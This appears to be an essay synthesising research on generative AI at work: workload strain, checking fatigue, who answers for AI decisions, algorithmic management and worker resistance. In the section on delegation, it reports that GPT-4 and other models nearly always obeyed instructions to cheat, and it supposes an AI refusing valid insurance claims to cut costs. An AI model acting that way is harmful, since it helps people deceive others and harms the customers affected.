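In more exposed occupations, a score for the whole job does not show which tasks AI will take over. Shao's experts thought AI needed the least human help with routine work whose results were easy to check. AI might therefore write up an insurance adjuster's interviews and leave her to negotiate with claimants. It might equally propose a settlement for each claim and leave her to enter the details, and her occupation's exposure score would be the same.

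## What is the working day like once AI takes the routine tasks?

Suppose AI takes over an insurance adjuster's forms and filing and leaves her the disputed claims. If her employer fills the time saved with more disputed claims, she will do more of the hard thinking that people tend to avoid and less of the familiar work that can be restful. Her job could become more tiring, even though she was glad to lose the forms and filing.

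An invented example shows how large the effect might be. The adjuster works eight hours a day, three on judgement and five on routine, and her strain depends only on the judgement:

Strain = (hours of judgement)²

Squaring makes each hour harder than the one before, so the third hour adds 5 points of strain (9 − 4) and a seventh would add 13 (49 − 36). AI then takes over four of her five routine hours:

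| What happens to the four hours | Judgement | Routine | Free | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the day before AI) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Her employer fills them with judgement | 7 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
| Her employer leaves them free | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| She spends one checking AI's work and has three free | 4 | 1 | 3 | 16 |

If her employer fills the freed time with more work, her day becomes more than five times as tiring. If the time is left free, she does the same amount of judgement work as before and has half the day to herself. In the last row, checking counts as judgement, so her strain rises even though she has three hours off. The formula doesn't count the rest she gets in those hours, so it probably overstates her strain.

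That strain rises with the square of the hours of judgement is a guess. If it rose in proportion to those hours, filling the saved time with more judgement would raise strain only from 3 to 7. Either way, the day becomes more tiring only if AI saves a lot of time, harder work fills that time, and the work is still hard with AI's help.

### Where the saved time goes

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half had saved almost no time. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the savings are probably larger now.

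People who saved more time did not report producing more (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, conclude that workers mostly kept the time as leisure on the job. Their figures only partly support this, because leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points of users' time at work, less than the time they saved. But people who saved more time were happier with their jobs, even when their output was the same. Saving an extra 10 per cent of working time was associated with a gain in satisfaction of about 0.4 points, on a scale from −5 to 5. The workers supplied all the answers themselves, so those who like AI may have exaggerated both the time they saved and their satisfaction.

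*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using software records of what people did. A six-month trial at 66 large firms gave a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Copilot cut regular users' email time by 3.6 hours a week and gave them about four more hours of uninterrupted time. Across everyone who received Copilot, including people who hardly used it, the saving on email was 1.3 hours. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, found no sign that people had taken on new responsibilities.

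This is good evidence that saved time does not automatically fill with harder work, but weaker evidence about what happens once employers expect the savings. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so managers had little reason to redesign jobs or raise targets. We also can't tell from the records whether the uninterrupted hours were a relief or just let people think hard for longer.

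Employees at one American technology company of about 200 people chose to fill the time AI saved with more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the company from April to December 2025 and published early findings in 2026. Ye told Laura Counts, a writer for the university's business school, that she regularly watched people work, attended their meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. According to ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*, the company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

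Ranganathan and Ye found that people worked faster and for more of the day. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running while they did something else. They also took on work that had belonged to other people. Product managers, for example, used their new freedom to write code, which gave software engineers extra reviewing that nobody seems to have planned.

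Ye was surprised that people enjoyed the momentum of prompting and experimenting, but felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. The professionals with mobile email had a similar experience, since they too had chosen each small extension of the working day. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, recognised the pattern from his own work as a software developer. He often runs two or three projects at once with AI, and finds that an hour or two of this uses up almost all his mental energy for the day.

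The study had no comparison group, so the company might have become busier even without AI. Its employees were also free to expand their own jobs, which claims clerks usually can't do. Close observation like this is a good way to learn how extra work gradually builds up, but it can't show how common this is elsewhere.

Ye also worries that managers will come to treat the extra output as normal. That has already happened to some people. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, quotes one whose bosses now assign more work and allow less time for it because they think AI makes everything faster. Another had to take over data science work after AI-related layoffs. Others in the study said AI had made their work easier.

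The Korean and American findings are easier to reconcile if people's use of saved time depends on what they gain from doing more work. Suh and Oh suggest that many of their workers had fixed quotas, so they lost nothing by finishing early. The American employees could use the time to impress colleagues or start a project they had put off for months. A clerk with a daily quota of claims would probably keep the saved time for themselves until somebody raised the quota.

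### The work of checking

When AI does a task, someone often has to check the result. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies in January 2026. They defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had experienced it. Some described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that the researchers asked whether people had "ever" felt this way, so some of the 14 per cent may have felt it only once. The question also named AI as the cause of the fatigue, and people can't always tell what has tired them.

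Close oversight was the most tiring way to use AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that people whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight put in 14 per cent more mental effort than others, and reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Reading and interpreting AI-written text requires this kind of oversight, while leaving an AI agent to complete administrative tasks requires less.

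According to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*, survey respondents who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks scored 15 per cent lower on burnout, which mainly measures emotional exhaustion, but no lower on mental fatigue. They apparently felt better about their jobs but found the day just as tiring. If employers had filled all the saved time with harder work, these people should have been more tired than others. The result fits better with a mixture, in which some people were given harder work and others got the time back.

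An employer's expectations also seem to matter. People who thought their organisation expected more of them because of AI had fatigue scores 12 per cent higher, about the same difference as for close oversight. Those who thought their organisation valued work-life balance had scores 28 per cent lower. The direction of cause is unclear, because exhausted people may judge their employer more harshly.

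Respondents answered the survey only once, so the same doubt applies to all of its results. Someone with a difficult job may have to watch AI closely and would be tired anyway. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on how to introduce AI and so has a commercial interest in a problem that better management can solve. The results are still useful as an early warning, but they don't establish how AI affects people.

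*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports that software developers found work less demanding with AI than without it when researchers set them tasks of similar difficulty. But when the developers rated their everyday tasks, they rated the 120 they had done with AI as more demanding than the 325 they had done without it. The everyday comparison could be misleading, because the developers may have turned to AI for tasks that were already hard. Another possible explanation is that AI helps with neat, self-contained problems but adds effort in a large, messy project.

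Other studies of software work describe the extra effort but do not establish whether it outweighs the time saved. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 44 practitioners at nine organisations, who had saved time but had also spent effort explaining the context to AI and correcting and verifying its output. The researchers conclude that AI moves mental work towards oversight, and that its effect on the total is undetermined. A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reads AI's results line by line for fear of being held responsible for a mistake. That person would find checking less tiring if they faced less blame, even if AI made just as many errors.

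*From Gains to Strains* (2025), a survey of 442 developers, links AI adoption to burnout through heavier workloads and pressure from the organisation. Developers with more autonomy in general, and more opportunity to learn, were less affected, as Karasek's demand-control model would predict. An adjuster who can decide which of AI's results to check, and when, may cope with a volume of checking that would exhaust someone who has to approve each result as it arrives.

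### When AI helps with the hard part

The example of the adjuster assumes that her judgement takes as much effort as it did before. But AI can help with difficult work too. In Suh and Oh's survey, the task on which AI saved the most time was problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8 per cent. If AI reduces the effort of each hour of judgement to a fraction, e, of what it was, the formula becomes:

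Strain = (e × hours of judgement)²

If the hours of judgement rise from three to seven, AI would have to cut the effort of each hour by about 57 per cent, to e = 3/7, to keep strain at its original 9.

Microsoft tested how much Copilot reduces mental effort at a multinational IT services company. Employees used a collection of documents to write training materials and a standard operating procedure, which gives step-by-step instructions for a job. Twenty-six had Copilot and 22 did not. After each of the project's six tasks, they rated the mental effort it took from 1 to 10. On average, the ratings fell by 6.3 per cent with each task for people with Copilot and rose by about 2 per cent for the others.

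If both groups started at the same level, the Copilot users would have finished about a third below the others. For the adjuster, cutting the effort of each hour by a third would reduce the strain of a seven-hour day from 49 to about 22, but the day would still be more than twice as tiring as her day before AI.

Those assumptions are generous for a small trial run by the company that sells Copilot. Microsoft does not say whether it randomly assigned people to the two groups. Everyone also had the same project, so the trial could not show what happens when an employer gives Copilot users more to do. It does show that AI can make demanding work feel easier during a short document project.

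A longer study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covered 5,172 customer support agents at a company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during online chats, and agents could edit or ignore them. With its help, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, among agents with less than six months' experience, AI reduced the share who left by about 10 percentage points, from 25 per cent. This suggests that a denser working day is not always more exhausting, since exhausted agents might have left sooner.

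This may be partly because the work became more pleasant. Customers often swear at support agents or type in capital letters. Once agents had AI, the tone of customers' messages improved by 0.18 points on a scale from −1 to 1, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 per cent of chats. AI also saved more time on problems that an agent had seldom dealt with (15 per cent) than on the most familiar ones (10 per cent). So it helped more where agents would otherwise have had to search for an answer than with routine cases.

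The evidence is weaker on turnover than on productivity. An agent can leave only once, so the economists could not compare the same person before and after getting AI. They also warn that the company may have favoured agents it expected to keep. People can also stay in a job that tires them. Managers told the economists that companies commonly raise performance targets when too many agents meet them, which could make an easier job hard again.

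Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial of a similar assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience could use it to diagnose customers' problems and propose solutions. Their chats became 1.1 per cent shorter on average and their ratings from customers rose slightly. But agents whose previous ratings were in the top fifth did worse, with customers rating them lower and coming back more often with the same problem.

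Customer service agents at Alibaba deal with two or three customers at once. When the best agents used AI, they spent longer away from each chat while answering other customers, and then took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well. If so, AI can disrupt useful routines as well as take over dull ones, and this could hurt the people with the best routines most.

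None of these large studies measured how tired people felt. Turnover, customers' ratings and hours spent on email are only indirect evidence of fatigue, and there still seems to be no large randomised trial of employees' fatigue over months of working with AI. The evidence that AI makes work more tiring therefore comes from surveys and interviews, while the better-designed studies suggest indirectly that it doesn't have to.

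### Losing interest in the rest of the job

A day with AI could also be duller. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments with about 3,500 people, which Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and their colleagues published in 2025. Participants did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did the next without it, while others did both unaided. When people who had used ChatGPT then had to work alone, their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

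The researchers think that people felt less connected to work they did not fully control. Another possibility is that an ordinary task feels slow after one that AI has made easy. The tasks in the experiments were short, and people who switch between the two kinds of work every day might get used to it. The researchers recommend that employers rotate employees between work with AI and work without it, although motivation dropped at that switch in the experiments.

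Checking AI's work could make people both tired and bored. If AI proposes 40 settlements and 39 are right, an adjuster has to pay attention to all 40 but has little to work out for herself. Elsbach and Hargadon would not count this checking as rest, because it needs constant attention. It would replace filing photographs in her day without giving her the same relief.

Ye suggests that companies schedule breaks and let people deal with AI's output in batches instead of as it arrives. According to Search Engine Journal, Bedard and colleagues recommend limiting how many AI agents each person oversees. An employer could also leave some of the routine work with employees. If AI took only two of the adjuster's five routine hours and her employer filled both with judgement work, she would have five hours of judgement and three of routine, and her strain would be 25 instead of 49.

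The employer would give up two hours of extra judgement a day in return, based on an untested idea. He might make up some of that loss if fewer people left. In Bedard and colleagues' survey, 34 per cent of workers with brain fry actively intended to quit, compared with 25 per cent of those without it. But people who already want to leave may be quicker to say their work exhausts them.

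## Who decides and who is answerable when AI shares the work?

When an adjuster approves 40 settlements proposed by AI, she decides very little herself, but a customer who thinks his offer is too low will still complain to her. Knight expected judgement and responsibility to go together, but an employer can hand decisions to AI and leave the same person answerable for them.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and the other five, who ranged from fast-food staff to a recruiting director, had work that AI scheduled or steered. AI played a different part in each group:

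| What AI does | Example | Who decides | Who has to justify the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Marks a possible bleed on a scan | The radiologist | The radiologist |
| Decides | Refuses a loan | AI | The banker, to the customer |
| Directs | Assigns fast-food staff to their stations | AI, unless someone objects | Anyone who departs from AI's plan |

The doctors' role had changed least. They still made the final decision and answered for it, so they mainly wanted to know when to doubt the software. One radiologist wanted a warning when a scan was of poor quality or unlike the software's training data.

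The bankers had a harder time. Software approved or refused each loan, and they had to tell the customer. One said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers had seen the software turn down people who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, and had little way to add these circumstances to the application.

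Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for arrangements in which workers answer for outcomes that an AI system has partly or fully decided. The clerk who turned down the right to settle small claims illustrates the problem. Discretion was worth minus $2 a week to her. If AI settles the claims and she still answers for them, she avoids the effort of deciding but loses the benefit of better decisions and the pleasure of choosing. That leaves her with $10 of expected blame and $4 of pay risk, a total of minus $14. Even if AI made half as many mistakes, and this halved both the blame and the pay risk, the total would be minus $7, which is still worse for her than settling the claims herself.

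Long before AI, bank staff explained refusals that other people had decided on, and claims clerks enforced rules they did not write. But a clerk with a checklist can defend a refusal by pointing to the criterion that the claim failed to meet. A banker whose screen shows only "no" can't do this, and she has also lost the discretion that an adjuster has to judge each case.

The interviews are better evidence that this arrangement exists than that it is common. Each of AI's three roles appeared mainly in one line of work, so some of the bankers' trouble may come from banking itself, where staff regularly have to disappoint people. Lee and colleagues had published other material from the same sessions in 2024, so the software was older than today's AI. Today's AI can often give reasons for its decisions, but these would help the bankers only if they were the real reasons.

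### Who gets the blame for a shared mistake?

The clerk's example assumes that people would blame her as much for AI's decisions as for her own. They might blame AI instead, since many people distrust it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested this in four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An investigation then found that the pair had made a mistake, without saying which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the partner) to 100 (all with the employee). Some imagined that they were the employee themselves:

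| Employee and mistake | Partner is a person | Partner is AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discrimination (study 1) | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Someone else, false financial information (study 2) | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers (study 2) | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Oneself, unaffordable loans (study 3) | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| Someone else, discrimination (study 4) | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
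| Oneself, discrimination (study 4) | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

Participants gave the employee more of the blame in every comparison when the partner was AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee, though people usually like to excuse themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because AI seems less free to choose what it does, which leaves the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, this perception accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility. But participants rated each partner's freedom after assigning blame, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

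The scale may also have produced part of the effect. Participants could not assign responsibility to the bank that bought the system or the company that built it, so someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything could only move the slider towards the employee. All the studies used hypothetical scenarios set in a bank, and the researchers did not publish their analysis plan beforehand. At least in the first study, opinions also differed more about AI than about a human partner, so some participants evidently assigned most of the blame to the AI.

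An experiment with real money found much less difference. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Evaluators could give up points to punish the person who had made the choice, who lost three points for each one given up.

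People who chose selfishly without advice lost 16 points on average. Those who had followed selfish advice lost 13, whether the advice came from AI or a person, so AI and human advice were equally weak excuses. Evaluators held people who followed AI's selfish advice more responsible than those who followed a person's, but only by two points out of 100.

The gap was much larger in the bank studies, perhaps because it was unclear who was at fault. Leib and colleagues' evaluators knew what the adviser had recommended and who had made the final choice, but nobody in the imagined bank did. If so, an adjuster who works with AI has good reason to want a record of who decided what.

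People who ignored generous advice and chose selfishly lost 18 or 19 points, more than those who had received no advice. The experiment concerned selfishness, not honest error, but if the same is true at work, an adjuster who wrongly overrules AI will be in more trouble than if AI had given no advice. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that once AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An employee may therefore follow AI's advice because it is the safer choice for her, even when she thinks it is wrong.

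### Using AI to keep one's distance

People may still hope that AI will separate them from a choice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 Americans report ten private rolls of a die, for one cent per spot. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

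| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Fewer people were honest when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly how. The results were nearly the same in another experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. The honesty rate for the dial looks worse than it is, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, and someone choosing at random would pick it about 14 per cent of the time. But full cheating, not just partial cheating, was also more common with the vaguer instructions.

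When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked it of AI more than of a person. So vague instructions, more than AI, seem to let people distance themselves from the cheating. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat outright, even though they earned more by complying, while GPT-4 and the other models tested nearly always obeyed.

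A manager can get this kind of distance more easily than the employee who deals with the customer. A manager could tell AI to reduce the cost of claims without telling it to refuse valid ones. If AI then refuses them, the manager has not ordered it, and the adjuster has to tell the customer. This is a guess about how these findings combine, because Köbis and colleagues studied people who gave instructions, not those who had to explain the results.

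The employee may at least feel less responsible herself. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose how to save it. AI greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six options, depending on the group. The last problem had no solution, so everyone saw at least one crash.

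People whom AI left with only one option felt less responsible than those with more. They did not hold the developer more responsible in turn, so some of the responsibility disappeared. They also made better decisions than everyone else, because the one option left was the right answer. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, even though AI had removed most of their choices. Narrowing the options to two or four did not significantly improve accuracy.

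For someone who dislikes responsibility, being left with one option could be a relief, but other people may still hold them to account. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame for an automated system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for not noticing that a medical chatbot has recommended an unsuitable drug. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), people in this position have reason to fear punishment but no room to use their own judgement.

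The drone experiment also suggests how an employer could create such a position by accident. If two options are enough to make someone feel responsible, a choice between "approve" and "refer" might do so even when she has no time to read the claim. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that offering them should not satisfy laws that require human oversight of AI.

### When AI gives the orders

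In algorithmic management, software does some of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules or judging performance. The review *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) concludes that it reduces employees' autonomy and centralises decisions. In the fast-food restaurant that Lee and colleagues studied, staff lost discretion over what they did and where they stood. Someone came to check that they were following the system, and one worker said that staff would obey for a while and then go back to doing what they wanted.

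He also wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. He suspected that the software favoured faster workers but had no way to find out. He could have asked a human manager, or tried to swap, and he missed those conversations. A supply-chain analyst in the same study complained instead that people who ignored the system's plan disrupted everyone else's work.

Software rarely replaces human managers entirely. Cheon and Erickson (2025) found in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* that managers in Amazon's warehouses still look into the circumstances behind the tracking data and decide when to step in. But Lee and colleagues cite research on frontline supervisors who answer for what the software does without fully understanding it or being able to challenge it.

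Constant tracking could make this kind of work stressful. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) describes a European survey in which 75 per cent of workers reported constant time tracking, which seems high for European workers as a whole. Karasek's model predicts the most strain where software both sets a heavy workload and decides how people must handle it. Neither this figure nor the model shows how much stress algorithmic management causes in real jobs.

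The evidence on fairness is more favourable. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied people who collect goods from warehouse shelves. Some of their lists include heavier items or more walking, and workers worry about fairness when a manager hands the lists out, according to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. The experiment ran for 15 days in 2019 with 50 workers at an Alibaba warehouse (Olin Blog, 2021). Workers who got their lists from an algorithm thought the process fairer and completed more work than those who got them from a person. A second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results.

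The warehouse workers had no say over their lists in either group, so the experiment compared human with algorithmic instructions, rather than more discretion with less. Personal friendships don't influence an algorithm's instructions. Gouldner noticed something similar about written rules, which spared factory workers from personal orders. Someone who already has little discretion may reasonably prefer instructions from software, particularly if she thinks her supervisor is biased.

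Workers seem less pleased to have AI judge them. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment at a company that used AI to give employees performance feedback. The better quality of the feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that it came from AI had the opposite effect. By contrast, knowing about the algorithm helped in the warehouse, perhaps because the algorithm there listed goods to collect and did not evaluate the workers.

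An impartial manner can also hide a bad deal. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, paid 382 players of the computer game Minecraft to make a pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents:

| Manager | Average pay per round | Compared with a human manager |
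|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI's recommendation | 26 cents | No clear difference in fairness or motivation |
| AI that followed rules written by people | 18 cents | No clear difference in fairness or motivation |
| AI trained on people's ratings of videos | 11 cents | Less fair and less motivating |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 per cent less than human managers, yet workers did not feel more unfairly treated. Dong and colleagues call this silent exploitation, and think a low rating hurts less when it comes from something that can't disrespect you. But these workers never saw what a human would have paid them. The rule-based AI also gave nearly everyone an intermediate rating, the same rating most of them had given themselves. The players were mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes, and people who had to live on the wages would probably have examined their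 pay more closely.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults, found that 80 per cent would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15 per cent would be willing. The question did not mention pay or the alternative to the AI supervisor, and a warehouse worker with an unfair supervisor might answer differently from someone who likes hers. It also combined losing a human supervisor with taking orders from a machine, so the answers don't show which of these people objected to. Someone who likes clear instructions may still want a human to give them, and to listen to her when they make no sense.

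### When AI lightens responsibility and when it adds to it

A more accurate AI does not necessarily expose an employee to less blame, because she may have to answer for many more decisions. Suppose that AI makes mistakes half as often as the clerk would have done, but she now has to sign off 400 claims a week instead of settling 50, and each reprimand still costs her $20:

Expected blame = claims × error rate × chance of being blamed for an error × cost of each reprimand

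| Arrangement | Claims | Error rate | Chance of blame | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides | 50 | 1% | 100% | $10 |
| AI decides, and she answers for every error | 400 | 0.5% | 100% | $40 |
| AI decides, and she answers only for errors she could have caught | 400 | 0.5% | 10% | $4 |

AI quadruples the expected blame in one case and cuts it by more than half in the other, although the software and the number of claims are the same, because her employer holds her responsible for different things in the two cases.

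An employer can't fairly decide which errors an employee could have caught without looking at her working conditions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that a person's approval means little unless she has the time, information and incentive to challenge what AI proposes. An adjuster with two minutes per claim lacks the time. The bankers lacked the information, and the recruiting director, who had to defend only disagreements with AI, had an incentive to agree. An employer could remove that incentive by asking for reasons in a sample of all cases, including those where the employee agreed with AI.

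Bankers and adjusters would also need reasons they can pass on. Lee and colleagues recommend explaining to customers what would have changed the result, and giving staff a way to correct a decision when AI has missed something important. Staff who would rather not decide may not want that power themselves, but it would help if they could refer a case, such as a bankruptcy after a flood, to a colleague who has it.

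Employers will often have reasons to keep a person involved even when AI is more accurate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent of people wanted both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if the AI tool had proved better than humans at reading them. Only 3 per cent wanted AI alone. Having a human read the scan reassures the patient, but that is a poor reason to hold that person responsible for a scan they had no time to examine.

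Somebody still has to answer for AI's mistakes. *A Moral Agency Framework* argues that this should always be a person with real discretion. In an insurance company, that may be the manager who chose the software and set its targets, not the clerk who passes on the results. An employee who dislikes responsibility could then let AI decide without worrying about each claim. The drone experiment suggests a risk, since people given a single option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. If AI's one option is wrong, an employee who feels no responsibility for it may not look closely enough to notice.

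## When do workers accept AI in practice, and when do they resist it?

An adjuster who tells a researcher she would like AI to write up her interviews hasn't had to use it yet. Her behavior once she has the software is better evidence of whether she accepts it, although what she does also depends on what her employer allows and expects.

About half of employees in the United States and the euro area now use AI at work at least occasionally. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used it at least a few times a year, but only 32 per cent used it at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) cites European Central Bank figures showing that the share of workers using AI in 11 euro-area countries rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026.

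Figures from other surveys differ widely because the surveys count different things. Euronews (2026) reports that 15 per cent of people in the EU used generative AI for work in 2025, but this is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) counts only chatbots, which 38 per cent of employed Americans used for tasks at work. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of nearly 10,000 German employees surveyed used AI tools, but only 20 per cent used them frequently.

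### By choice or under orders

Some employees use AI because they want to, and others because their boss wants them to. Marcinkowski, Anicker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitor Digital Working Society*, found that use among German workers was growing and mostly voluntary. By contrast, Schawbel (2026), in *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum*, cites a survey in ten countries in which 60 per cent of employees felt pressured to use AI to be more productive. Schawbel runs the research agency that helped to conduct the survey. The two findings are compatible, because employees can feel pressured to use AI without being ordered to.

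Employers may be more willing to dismiss people for not using AI than employees realise. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* reports that 60 per cent of senior executives in one survey planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, while only 27 per cent of employees thought that refusing could get them fired. If most employees don't know they could lose their jobs, that risk can't explain why they use AI, though they may still worry about a poor review or a missed promotion.

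The clearest evidence on compulsion comes from an experiment by Lünich, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace*. In May 2026, about 2,800 German employees chose between imaginary AI systems that differed in several ways at once. Their choices depended most on whether they could decide when to use the system, and they clearly rejected compulsory use. The system's effect on their workload and the training it required mattered more to them than the quality of its output or whether their employer monitored their use of it.

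Workers may prefer voluntary AI use on average even if some employees want less discretion. Discretion over whether to use a tool, like the freedom to set one's own hours, is easy to live with, because someone who doesn't want to think about it can carry on as before. The average could also hide a minority who would rather have a rule about when to use AI.

### Refusing and pretending

In February 2026 Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees and asked those who had AI tools at work but seldom or never used them why not. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, gives their reasons:

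| Reason | Never use AI | Use AI infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worried about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

The most common reason people give for never having used AI is that they prefer their present way of working. This is not the same as preferring routine, because an adjuster who loves weighing up witnesses would give the same answer as a clerk who loves her checklist.

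Surveys by companies that sell software report stronger resistance. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Software Finder survey in which half of 1,005 American workers said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Another survey, by the AI company Writer and Schawbel's agency, found that 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The sabotage included deliberately producing poor work to make AI look ineffective, but also using unapproved AI systems and putting company information into public ones. Employees who did either of the last two may have done so because they like AI more than their employer does.

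Fortune (2026) reports a survey in 14 countries in which 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Another 33 per cent had not used AI at all. Fortune combines the two groups and concludes that roughly eight in ten workers avoid or reject the technology. But doing one job by hand in a month is a very weak form of rejection, and someone who has not used AI may never have been offered it.

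People also exaggerate or play down their use of AI. In Software Finder's survey, 13 per cent admitted to having pretended to use it while doing the task themselves. For a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's feedback could win them a longer contract. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, and they performed worse as a result.

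The workers feared that relying heavily on AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. Telling the evaluator about their strong record did not remove the effect. An employee may therefore reject good advice from AI to protect her reputation, even if, in private, she would have been happy to let AI decide.

### Which fears predict resistance?

Some workers resist AI because they fear losing their jobs. This fear was the main motive for 30 per cent of the people who admitted to sabotage in Writer's survey, and 45 per cent in Software Finder's survey said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable. But most employees don't expect to be replaced soon. In 2025 Gallup found that 15 per cent of American employees thought automation, robots or AI were likely to eliminate their job within five years, the same share as in 2023. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that German workers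 were not very worried about losing their jobs either, and were more critical of what AI would do to data protection, social contact and workers' say in company decisions.

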